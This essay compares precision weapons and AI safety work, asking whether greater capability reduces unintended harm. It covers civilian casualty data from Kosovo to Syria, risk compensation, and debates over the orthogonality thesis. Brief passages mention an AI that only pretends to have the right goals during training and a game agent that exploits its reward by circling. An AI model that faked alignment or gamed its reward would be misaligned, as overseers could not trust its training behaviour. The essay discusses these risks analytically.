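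Di Nucci accepts that some additional wars could be just, but asks whether they would make up for all the others. He also doubts that drones make war easier mainly by saving soldiers' lives. President Obama defended drone strikes in Pakistan partly by arguing that local people would see ground troops as an occupying army. Drone strikes are harder for journalists to cover and fall under different legal procedures. If these are the main reasons drones make war easier, public reporting and legal review would do more to restore the threshold for going to war than putting pilots back in danger.

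### Safety work and more powerful AI

The corresponding worry in AI is that safety research makes it easier to build and sell more powerful systems. For example, training with human feedback makes a model more reliable, and *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this may make some developers comfortable releasing more capable models. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen argues more broadly that the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it gives to whoever or whatever controls it, and that much alignment work speeds progress towards that power.

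Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, subtitled "a climb to Armageddon?", turn this worry into a formal puzzle. Imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb to a height where the fall could kill her, so you should not give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

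1. AI will eventually fail badly. They suggest counting a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety work raises the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Together, these premises imply that people should not work on AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues call this kind of conclusion highly implausible and challenge readers to say which premise is wrong. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous over time.

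An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The authors reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, while a powerful system can do great damage without precise aim. Even if AI helped with safety, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect failures, but the argument needs failure to be nearly certain. Safety work that made an eventual failure ten times as bad would still reduce expected harm if it cut the chance of failure from 100 percent to less than 10 percent. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen and Hawthorne, with Simon Goldstein, map out ways humanity could survive.

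The second premise fails if people can limit the damage, for example by putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that damage is harder to undo than to cause, and that some of it, such as death, is permanent. They add that measures to limit damage may delay a failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could let a climber get higher and still make her fall less severe. They also concede that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until AI can cause that much.

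Another reply is that the size of the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is clearly right, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. The authors agree, but say that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway. A run of safe years might also attract funding and bring the final disaster sooner. The argument then rests on a factual claim about how investors and developers respond to safety, which the climber story cannot establish.

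The third premise also assumes that all safety work helps AI become more capable, as chalk helps a climber go higher. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that the central safety proposal is to pause development, which would stop AI from becoming more capable. Another pointed out that people are rushing ahead without any promising alignment method. If so, withholding safety research would not keep AI weak. Some safety research does make systems more capable, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers report such effects and favour work that improves safety without them. Anthropic's comparison with a mountain guide similarly concerns a safer system that people trust with more dangerous tasks.

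How much of the safety gain developers would use up depends on their incentives. In one version of the model in *Notes on risk compensation*, a developer chooses a level of capability C to maximise

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The second factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which rises with the amount of safety work S. The constant k is how much the developer prefers no AI to a catastrophe. The developer's best choice of capability is C = S − k, so more safety work leads to more capability. The table uses k = 1 and assumes capability beyond 3 brings no further benefit.

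| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Early safety work makes catastrophe more likely because it leads the developer to build something risky. Once capability reaches its limit, further safety work only reduces the risk. Aviation had a similar history. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. But after flying became common, safety work greatly reduced the crash rate per flight. It is much less clear whether AI developers are near such a limit, since a more capable model has so far usually been worth having.

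Competition can make the offset larger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which firms can trade safety for performance. A breakthrough in alignment makes every system safer at a given level of performance, but firms may then take more risk to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. Total risk can even rise in the model, though only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. Firms that already ignore safety and maximize performance cannot respond this way, so for them any safety improvement reduces risk.

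One experiment casts some doubt on the idea that people adjust closely to the level of danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and the researchers varied the maximum risk. Unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the size of the risk or the participants' general willingness to take risks. If real developers behave this way, falling behind a rival would make them more reckless, but safer technology by itself would not.

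Rules can also change what developers do with a safety gain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak safety standards for the second company alone can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no standards. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance, because they commit each company to doing its part.

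## The view that restraint comes from aims and rules

Some scholars think greater capability does not by itself increase or reduce unintended harm. Accurate weapons and intelligent machines make it easier to achieve an aim, whatever it is. The amount of harm depends on the aims of the people or systems in charge and on what the rules forbid.

### Precise restraint and precise coercion

In *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, conflict researchers Marius Bales and Max Mutschler (2026) describe a Russian cruise missile hitting a power substation in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv. The surrounding apartment blocks stayed standing, but the people inside lost heat, light and water. Bales and Mutschler argue that cutting off these services was the purpose of the strike, and that restraint comes from political systems rather than from precision.

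Precise restraint means using accuracy to hit a military target and spare the civilians nearby, while precise coercion means hitting what civilians depend on to make them give up or leave. The two may look the same in a count of people killed by explosions, because a strike on a substation may kill nobody that day. Coercion is meant to make civilians suffer, so a country that switched to it from area bombing could cause less unintended harm even as civilians suffered more.

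Accuracy also lets air forces coerce with fewer aircraft. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bombed farms, water plants, fishing boats and bridges in the parts of Yemen held by the Houthis, an armed movement. Bales and Mutschler think the two countries would have considered it wasteful to carpet-bomb most of these targets with unguided bombs. In the Vietnam era, one small target required dozens of aircraft, and hardly any well is worth that many. Coercion doesn't require accuracy, though. Air forces in the Second World War attacked civilians with crude bombs, which could hit a target as large as a city. Guided weapons also make it worthwhile to attack small targets that would not have justified a raid before.

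In a simple model, an attacker chooses the strike with the highest value of

M − w × C

where M is the military gain, C is the civilian harm and w is how much the attacker minds that harm. Suppose that with unguided bombs the only option is to bomb a whole district, for a gain of 5 and a harm of 10. Guided bombs add two options: an arms depot in the district (gain 5, harm 1) and the city's waterworks (gain 1, harm 30). The numbers are invented.

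| Attacker | w | Unguided bombs | Guided bombs | Civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to spare civilians | 0.4 | District | Depot | Falls from 10 to 1 |
| Does not care | 0 | District | Depot, because it takes fewer bombs | Falls from 10 to 1 |
| Wants civilians to suffer | −0.4 | District | Waterworks | Rises from 10 to 30 |

All three attackers get the same new bombs. The attacker who does not care about civilians does less harm even without restraint, because destroying only the depot takes fewer resources. Rules work by removing options. If a rule protected only the waterworks, the attacker who wants civilians to suffer would go back to bombing the district. A rule would have to protect both to leave only the depot as a target.

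### What makes leaders mind civilian deaths

Bales and Mutschler think political institutions largely determine how much leaders mind civilian deaths. In a democracy, journalists report the deaths, and the pictures can turn the public against a war and lose the government votes. Leaders also have to take independent courts into account. An autocrat can hide or justify the deaths through state media, silence opponents and ignore judges. The ten-day pause in the strategic bombing of Baghdad after the Al Firdos strike in 1991 fits this account.

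The argument draws on *A New Autocratic Way of War?* (Bales and Mutschler, 2025), which compares how Saudi Arabia and the Emirates fought in two wars. In Yemen they led the campaign themselves, and more than a third of the air raids hit civilian sites. In Syria they flew in an American-led coalition against the Islamic State, under American targeting rules, and kept more closely to military targets. Since the same two countries fought in both wars, their own skill and equipment are unlikely to explain the difference. But the Americans also supplied intelligence about targets, which is a form of capability, and the Saudis had more at stake in a war on their own border.

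Pressure from abroad also helped for a while. According to Bales and Mutschler, attacks on civilians in Yemen declined after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi drew attention to the war, and rose again when UN monitoring weakened. CNA (2019), an American research organisation, found that US efforts to influence the campaign temporarily reduced how often strikes caused civilian casualties, but the United States did not sustain those efforts. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the Emirates became a democracy in those years, so foreign pressure can evidently provide some of the restraint that voters provide in a democracy.

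*The Impact of Precision Strike Technology* (Mutschler, Bales and Meininghaus, 2024) found that the Islamic State and the Houthis, armed groups that face no voters, also used precision weapons both to fight for territory and to weaken their enemies by attacking civilians and infrastructure.

### The record of democracies

Democracies have a worse record than this argument suggests. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants. In wars of attrition, they killed about as many civilians as autocracies did, and perhaps more. Downes found qualified support for the idea that accountability affects how democracies fight. Accountability can work against restraint, because voters may punish a leader for losing a war or losing soldiers, while foreign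 civilians have no vote. Most of these wars came before guided weapons were common, so the results are better evidence about the effect of political accountability than about the effect of precision. But democracies did not appear to kill fewer civilians in the more recent wars.

Elections can also push leaders towards remote strikes. Chavez and Gannon (2023) argue that leaders at risk of losing office shift towards high-tech force, which endangers fewer troops and gives them more control over operations and how those operations look to the public. For example, a president can order a drone strike but cannot direct how soldiers enter an enemy city. Voters cannot punish anyone for deaths they never learn about, and E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox* highlights the secrecy around remote operations and officials' talk of "surgical" strikes.

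Some attacks by democracies are hard to distinguish from precise coercion. Militaries often justify striking civilian property by saying that fighters also use it. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in the Yale Law Journal that attacks on such "dual-use" objects have made the legal distinction between military and civilian targets less clear over several decades, and that the United States played a critical part in this. A substation may supply a barracks as well as a neighbourhood, so observers cannot infer the attacker's aim from the target alone.

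Israel's war in Gaza is the hardest case for the thesis, because Israel has elections, courts and a vocal public, yet its precision weapons have caused immense civilian harm. Bales and Mutschler reply that the case sharpens their argument. In their account, Israel widened its definition of military targets to include fighters' homes and high-rise buildings, and accepted high civilian casualties. Over the same period, checks on Benjamin Netanyahu's government came under sustained pressure, and V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, downgraded Israel from a liberal to an electoral democracy. They see a similar erosion in the United States under Donald Trump. They grant that Hamas's use of dense urban areas and the trauma of the October 7 attack also mattered.

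This reply risks making the thesis impossible to refute. If researchers call a democracy "eroding" whenever it kills many civilians, no war could count against it. To test the thesis, researchers would have to rate each country's courts, parliament and press before a war and then see whether the ratings predict civilian harm. Downes's results suggest that they would predict it only weakly. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that an air force is more careful when someone with power over it objects to civilian deaths.

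### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the corresponding claim about AI in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

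In Bostrom's argument, a planner predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one that best serves its goal. The same method works whether the goal is to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and getting better at it does not change the goal. David Hume's theory that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone would support this, since an agent could then learn everything about what is good and still have no desire to do it. But the argument does not depend on Hume's theory. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

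The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that harmful goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI when they defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) comes close to the stronger claim when it says that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". That is a prediction about real systems, so it needs evidence about how they learn.

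### Could an AI reason its way to better goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence like ours but greater. But people with general intelligence can reconsider their goals, and someone brought up to maximise paperclips could come to see that as pointless. A system that never questions its goal has only instrumental intelligence, like a chess program, and Müller and Cannon doubt this would be enough to threaten humanity.

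Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an AI could reconsider its goal but would need a standard for comparing the alternatives. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its aim is still to maximise paperclips, so it would judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and would usually keep the goal it has.

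There are exceptions. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to smash a paperclip maximiser unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises it a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser changes its goal to get the paperclips. Because of such cases, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes strong and weak versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version says that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, while the weak version says only that some environment allows it. The paper's examples count against only the strong version.

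Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, and people often seem not to have one. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that the closest human equivalent is a basic drive such as hunger, which people do not reason themselves out of. An AI with many loose and conflicting goals might still change them in ways the paperclip example does not capture.

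Another hope is that moral facts exist and a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover and obey them. Häggström notes that this assumes that the facts exist, that an intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of metaethicists, who study the foundations of ethics, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such facts exist. Only 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate by themselves. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. The true share is probably lower because realists tend to reject internalism.

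Even internalism would offer little protection. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers but feel no urge to behave well. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor's moral judgements are genuine. Similarly, Dung argues, an AI could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

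Acting on the moral facts might not be good for humans either. As Häggström recounts, Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. An AI that followed it might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

### Values that come with training

A more practical objection is that today's methods would be unlikely to produce a brilliant paperclip maximiser, even if one is possible. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose argument Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely linked to learning in general. If so, developers could not easily remove the moral ability without damaging the system's other abilities.

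Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares learning values with learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, and a person writing down human values may leave out something just as important. A system trained on many pictures of faces almost never leaves out the nose. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, the remaining errors may be small enough to tolerate. Grace adds that this argument would fail if a system only pretended to have the right goals during training.

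Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. No agent can examine every course of action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could unfold in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. An intelligent agent therefore needs values that direct its attention to a few promising options, and language models absorb such values from human writing. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest people as raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

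Chess programs also show a gap in this argument. They beat every human because they are good at judging which positions are promising, and that judgement contains no ethics. An agent needs some way to narrow its options, but one suited to making paperclips would be enough. Heylighen's case is strongest for models that only imitate human text, but developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. Dung points out that reinforcement learning can train systems to pursue almost any reward, and cites a video-game player that collects points by moving in circles indefinitely. He leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce the full range of real-world skills.

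Models pick up values along with knowledge, as Heylighen expects, but those values can also be muddled. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models mix up moral, grammatical and economic value, even before developers train them to follow instructions. In one analysis of a model's internal representations, a scale meant to track grammaticality correlated at 0.14 with people's ratings of grammar and at 0.68 with their ratings of morality. OpenAI's GPT representations did not mix morality with economic value.

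### Common ground and a test

People who give most weight to aims and rules can accept much of what the optimists and the critics say. An air force that wants to spare civilians needs accurate weapons, and a well-meaning AI needs foresight, so greater capability should reduce the harm such agents cause. They can also agree with Conetta that attackers may use the gain to strike riskier targets, up to whatever limit they set on civilian deaths, but that limit is a choice and can be lowered.

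Evidence that harm falls as capability rises, while aims and rules stay the same, would count against this view. The attacker who does not care about civilians shows how that could happen, so capability may make a difference by itself. A more defensible version of the view is that aims and rules matter more than capability does. That claim would fail if the harm done by careful, indifferent and hostile agents fell by similar amounts as they became more capable.

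AI developers usually improve abilities and safety training together, so their effects are hard to separate. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett note growing evidence that more capable models agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety work. Across nine studies with 3,895 participants, they found that people inferred from an AI's intelligence that it understood morality and was motivated to act on it. A fair test of capability's own effect would compare models of different ability that had received the same safety training, or none.

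## Whether guided weapons reduced civilian deaths per strike

If accuracy alone protects civilians, each bomb should have killed fewer of them as air forces switched to guided weapons. Guided weapons made up 8 percent of the bombs in the 1991 Gulf War, about a third in Yugoslavia in 1999, and about 65 percent in Afghanistan and in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*.

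Several groups have counted the civilians who died in these campaigns. But the campaigns also differed in their targets, the number of people living nearby and the quality of their intelligence, so a difference in death rates can't be attributed to accuracy alone.

### Kosovo and Afghanistan

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. *Targeting and Proportionality during the NATO Bombing Campaign against Yugoslavia* (Fenrick, 2001) reports that NATO aircraft released 23,614 bombs and missiles, 35 percent of them guided. That August a Human Rights Watch team inspected more than 250 sites and checked the Yugoslav government's records against what it found. It confirmed that the bombing had killed 489 to 528 civilians in 90 incidents. Yugoslav officials had given figures from 1,200 to 5,700.

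The share of bombs that were guided was much larger in Afghanistan in 2001 than in the Kosovo campaign. Yet Conetta (2002) found in *Operation Enduring Freedom* that more civilians died in Afghanistan, although the Americans dropped fewer bombs there. He estimated 1,000 to 1,300 civilian deaths by the end of 2001. StrategyPage's *Afghanistan* (2002), a brief item on a military news site, gives a total of 22,000 American bombs, about 60 percent of them guided. That total runs to April 2002, three months longer than Conetta's count, so dividing his count by it understates civilian deaths per bomb.

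| | Kosovo 1999 | Afghanistan 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 23,614 | Under 22,000 |
| Guided share | 35% | About 60% |
| Civilians killed | 489–528 | 1,000–1,300 |
| Deaths per 100 munitions | 2.1–2.2 | At least 4.5–5.9 |

On these figures, the death rate at least doubled. But the two counts used different methods. Human Rights Watch inspected the damage in person, while Conetta relied on Western sources. According to an article reposted by CASI, a campaign against sanctions on Iraq, the Associated Press counted only 500 to 600 deaths in Afghanistan. Dividing even that count by all 22,000 bombs gives 2.3 to 2.7 deaths per 100 bombs, slightly more than in Kosovo.

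Suppose a guided bomb kills half as many civilians on average as an unguided one. By a rough calculation, raising the guided share from 35 to 60 percent should then have cut civilian deaths per bomb by about 15 percent. If deaths per bomb doubled instead, other features of the Afghan campaign must have made each bomb about 2.4 times as deadly to civilians.

Conetta blamed the mix of weapons, unreliable intelligence, and the decision to bomb Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders in their houses, which left little margin for error. The mix of weapons was partly a matter of accuracy, because the Americans relied heavily on satellite guidance, which is cheaper and more flexible than laser guidance but less accurate. According to *Disappearing the Dead* (Conetta 2004), half the bombs with the standard satellite kit landed within 10.3 metres of the aimpoint in tests. As late as 1998, the American military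 reserved the word "precision" for weapons that achieved 3 metres.

Better guidance would not have fixed the other two problems. Conetta mentions several reports that Afghan allies tricked the Americans into bombing their rivals, and a perfectly accurate bomb would still have hit those rivals.

Guided bombs may also have been used more often where civilians were at greater risk, which would make them look more harmful than they are. In Kosovo, Human Rights Watch could identify the weapon in only 28 of the 90 incidents in which civilians died. Guided weapons accounted for 21 of those 28, or 75 percent, but only 35 percent of all weapons used. They may have been easier to recognise from the wreckage. But the 21 incidents include all the deadly attacks on bridges and around Belgrade, where a crew with unguided bombs would have had to accept far more risk to civilians or stay away.

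Counting deaths per bomb also makes guided bombs look worse than counting deaths per hit, because a guided bomb is more likely to destroy its target. StrategyPage puts accuracy at about 75 percent in Afghanistan and 40 percent in Kosovo. If those are the shares of bombs that hit, deaths per 100 hits still rose, from a little over 5 in Kosovo to at least 6 in Afghanistan. The gap is so small that errors in any of these figures could close it. The comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that using a larger share of guided bombs guarantees fewer deaths, but it can't show that guided bombs caused more.

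### Why an accurate bomb kills bystanders

A 2,000-pound bomb holds 945 pounds of an explosive about a fifth more powerful than TNT, inside a heavy steel case. On average, it leaves a crater about 15 metres across and 5 metres deep. Conetta puts the safe distance for unprotected troops at about 1,000 metres, or 500 metres for a 500-pound bomb. During the Afghan war, a satellite-guided bomb that exploded within 100 metres of a friendly position killed eight coalition troops and injured more than 20 people, including the future president, Hamid Karzai.

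A delayed fuse can let a building's walls absorb some of the blast, but the building may still collapse, and broken masonry from the walls also injures people.

A simple model shows what accuracy has to do with this. Suppose people are spread evenly over an area, with D of them per square kilometre, and a bomb kills everyone within R kilometres. The expected number of deaths is

D × πR²

The formula does not include how far the bomb misses its target. In a uniformly crowded district, a bomb that lands 300 metres off course kills as many people, on average, as one that lands on target.

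For a 2,000-pound bomb with an R of 35 metres, the circle covers about 0.004 square kilometres. Conetta estimates that much of the 2003 fighting outside Baghdad took place in areas with about 100 people per square kilometre. At that density the circle would contain 0.4 people on average, compared with 38 in a city district with 10,000 people per square kilometre. Buildings would shield many of them, but the choice of district can still matter far more than a few metres of accuracy.

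Accuracy protects bystanders when fewer people are at the aimpoint than around it, as with a depot that has no houses next to it. Accuracy also makes smaller bombs practical, but in Iraq in 2003 the coalition used 5,119 bombs of 2,000 pounds, 99 percent of them guided.

### Iraq in 2003

The coalition used 29,199 bombs and missiles in the invasion. Conetta estimates that 68 percent of them were guided, and Human Rights Watch estimates 65 percent. Conetta also estimates that, on average, half of the guided weapons would land within about 8 metres of their aimpoints, so some aimed at the centre of a building would hit the street or the house next door.

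Any strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's personal approval. Conetta cites a July 2003 New York Times report that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and all were approved.

Other insiders gave different numbers, but in every version officials approved most of the strikes. Marc Garlasco, formerly the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, told Salon (*When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?*, 2007) that about 300 targets were over the limit in January 2003. The Air Force cut that number to about 25 by changing the angle of attack, the fuse and the size of the bomb. Officials then approved all of these except a hotel and a ministry building where foreign journalists were staying. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the list had 24 to 28 targets and that the coalition hit 20 of them.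 The New York Times figure may include strikes that commanders proposed after the war began.

Garlasco's account also contains some of the best evidence in favour of accurate weapons. Planners changed only the method of attack, keeping the same targets, neighbourhoods and intelligence, and about 275 of 300 targets dropped below the limit. Accuracy made much of this possible, because a delayed fuse can contain a blast inside a building only if the bomb hits it.

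However, these were predictions from computer models that used outdated population figures, and nobody compared the predictions with actual deaths. A strike whose expected deaths fell from 35 to 29 would also count as a success and would no longer need Rumsfeld's signature, so planners had a strong reason to get below the limit of 30 but less reason to go much further.

Human Rights Watch spent a month investigating in Iraq and found that planned air strikes had mostly done little harm to civilians. It also found only one reported case of aircraft mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one, whereas in Yugoslavia aircraft had bombed many civilian convoys. It credited careful target selection, night bombing and delayed fuses as well as guided weapons.

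Many of the deaths came from 50 hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders. None of the strikes killed the intended person, but the four that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians. The Americans had often located the leaders by their satellite phones, whose positions were accurate only to within 100 metres. If the error in locating the target and the error in the bomb's flight are independent, they combine roughly as

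total error = √(location error² + bomb error²)

If the error in locating a person is 100 metres and the bomb's error is 10 metres, the total error is 100.5 metres. Reducing the bomb's error to 3 metres lowers the total by less than half a metre, to 100.04 metres. Only better information about the person's location would reduce the total much.

Commanders also learned little from the failures during the war. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the system for assessing strikes afterwards was "broken" because it couldn't keep up with the fighting. A working system might have led someone to cancel the remaining strikes after ten or twenty misses.

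### Drones and crewed aircraft

Drone operators can watch a target for hours before firing. If accuracy and information were enough to prevent civilian deaths, drones should have killed especially few civilians per strike.

Larry Lewis, an adviser to the US military, studied classified records of air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to the published summary, excerpted in Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), drones were "an order of magnitude more likely" than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties per engagement, but the two caused about the same number of casualties "per incident". The summary did not explain how an engagement differed from an incident, so critics of drones could quote the first figure and supporters the second.

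The geographer Derek Gregory, who writes the blog, asked Lewis what he meant. An engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians, Lewis explained in a reply quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. The two figures therefore fit together:

casualties per engagement = chance of harming civilians × casualties when that happens

The first factor was about ten times higher for drones, and the second was about the same. Drones did not necessarily cause more casualties in total, because crewed aircraft carried out far more attacks. Drones released 5 to 6 percent of all weapons. If their share of engagements was similar, a tenfold risk would mean they caused a little over a third of the casualties.

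The full study remained classified, so outsiders could not check whether drones and crewed aircraft had attacked similar targets. Avoiding civilian deaths is harder for a drone crew targeting suspected insurgents in villages than for a jet pilot bombing a firing position in the hills. Lewis himself did not expect the exact ratio to hold elsewhere or at other times.

Drones and crewed aircraft are also hard to separate, because crewed aircraft often attacked targets that drones had found. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a few months before the period Lewis studied, a drone tracked three vehicles that the Americans took for an enemy convoy. Two helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed 15 to 21 civilians. A count by type of aircraft would attribute those deaths to the helicopters.

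Both kinds of aircraft could use guided weapons, so poor aim is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski named limited training for drone crews and analysts as one reason. They also described many operations in Afghanistan in which troops believed they had attacked only fighters, until investigators found that many or all of the people attacked were civilians. Gregory suggests that close-up video makes drone crews feel as if they are fighting beside the soldiers they are protecting, so ordinary movements start to look hostile. His explanation is plausible but difficult to test.

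Other drone campaigns also suggest that the aircraft does not determine how many civilians die per strike. Britain carried out more than 300 drone strikes in Afghanistan and acknowledged civilian deaths in only one, which killed four farmers in March 2011, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Who is dying in Afghanistan's 1,000-plus drone strikes?* (2014). The United Nations found that 19 drone strikes killed civilians there in 2013. Britain may have been more careful or may have missed deaths. In Pakistan, the Bureau's figures show an average of more than three reported civilian deaths per CIA drone strike under President Bush and fewer than one under President Obama.

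Counts of civilian deaths in Pakistan depend on how researchers classify the unidentified dead. Lewis treated them as civilians in a 2014 report because the law of armed conflict requires soldiers to do so when in doubt. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* replies that this rule is good for deciding whether to fire but poor for estimating deaths, since some of the unidentified dead were almost certainly fighters. The article also notes that Lewis used only the minimum estimates of civilian deaths, which instead lowers the total.

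*Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?* (Zenko and Wolf, Council on Foreign Relations, 2016) reported that drone strikes were about thirty times more likely to kill a civilian than strikes by crewed aircraft. Zenko and Wolf's Foreign Policy article gave a ratio of 35, as quoted by Duck of Minerva (2016), a blog on world politics.

Unlike Lewis, Zenko and Wolf compared strikes from different wars. The drone strikes they studied took place in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and the crewed strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Their ratio therefore also reflects differences in the targets, how close civilians lived to them, and how accurately deaths could be counted. For drone strikes they averaged figures from three research groups, while for crewed strikes in Iraq and Syria they averaged the Pentagon's estimate with one from Airwars, a group that collects local reports.

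Zenko later repeated the comparison using only US government figures, in *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes in Pakistan, Yemen*. The government acknowledged 64 to 116 civilian deaths in 473 strikes outside the main war zones, or about 0.19 per strike. For Iraq and Syria it acknowledged 119 deaths in 12,354 strikes, or just under 0.01 per strike. The drone rate was about twenty times higher.

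But Zenko calls the official figure for Iraq and Syria "simply unbelievable". If the true number of deaths there was ten times higher and the drone figure was right, the ratio would fall from twenty to two. The military also counted an attack that destroyed 283 oil trucks as one strike, so a "strike" is not a consistent unit. Lewis's figure is better evidence because it at least comes from one country and one year. Neither figure supports the claim that drones are safer for civilians because they are precise.

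### Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2017

Guided weapons were central to the air war against the Islamic State. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of air strikes in northern Iraq and reported in 2017 that about one in five of the 103 coalition strikes in their sample had killed civilians. Under the official count that Zenko used, only about one strike in a hundred would have killed a civilian, even if each of the 119 people had died in a separate strike.

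With a random sample of that size, the true share would probably lie between 13 and 29 percent. But the reporters chose heavily bombed areas, so a strike on an oil truck in the desert, for example, could not be included. The result therefore does not represent the whole campaign, but it shows that the military was failing to count many deaths in those areas.

Khan later obtained 1,311 of the Pentagon's internal assessments of reported civilian casualties. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes the bombs as hitting their targets with "near-unerring accuracy" and blames the deaths mainly on the attackers' mistaken beliefs about those targets. In July 2016, American forces bombed what they thought were Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar in Syria and reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses where villagers were sheltering,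 killing more than 120 of the villagers. In another case, a strike killed a child whom analysts had mistaken for an "unknown heavy object" that a man was dragging into a fighting position.

The assessments cover only strikes that someone had reported as harmful, so they cannot show how often strikes killed civilians, but they can help explain why. Analysts sometimes had only seconds of video, and cameras could not see people inside buildings or under market awnings. In more than half of the cases the military accepted as credible, one or two civilians died because they entered the target area after the weapon had been fired. A wider camera view might have revealed some of them in time, but a more accurate missile would still have hit the area they had entered.

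Some weapons did miss. A bomb aimed at one car in Mosul in 2016 hit three cars and killed three civilians, partly because the officer in charge was saving more precise weapons for other strikes.

Lewis, who had examined such cases for the Pentagon, told Khan that commanders use new precision weapons for attacks they could not have made before, and that "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians". Conetta made the same argument about riskier targets, and Lewis had access to the military's own records. Still, this is an expert's judgment about a pattern, and nobody has published a count of the strikes that would not have gone ahead with older weapons.

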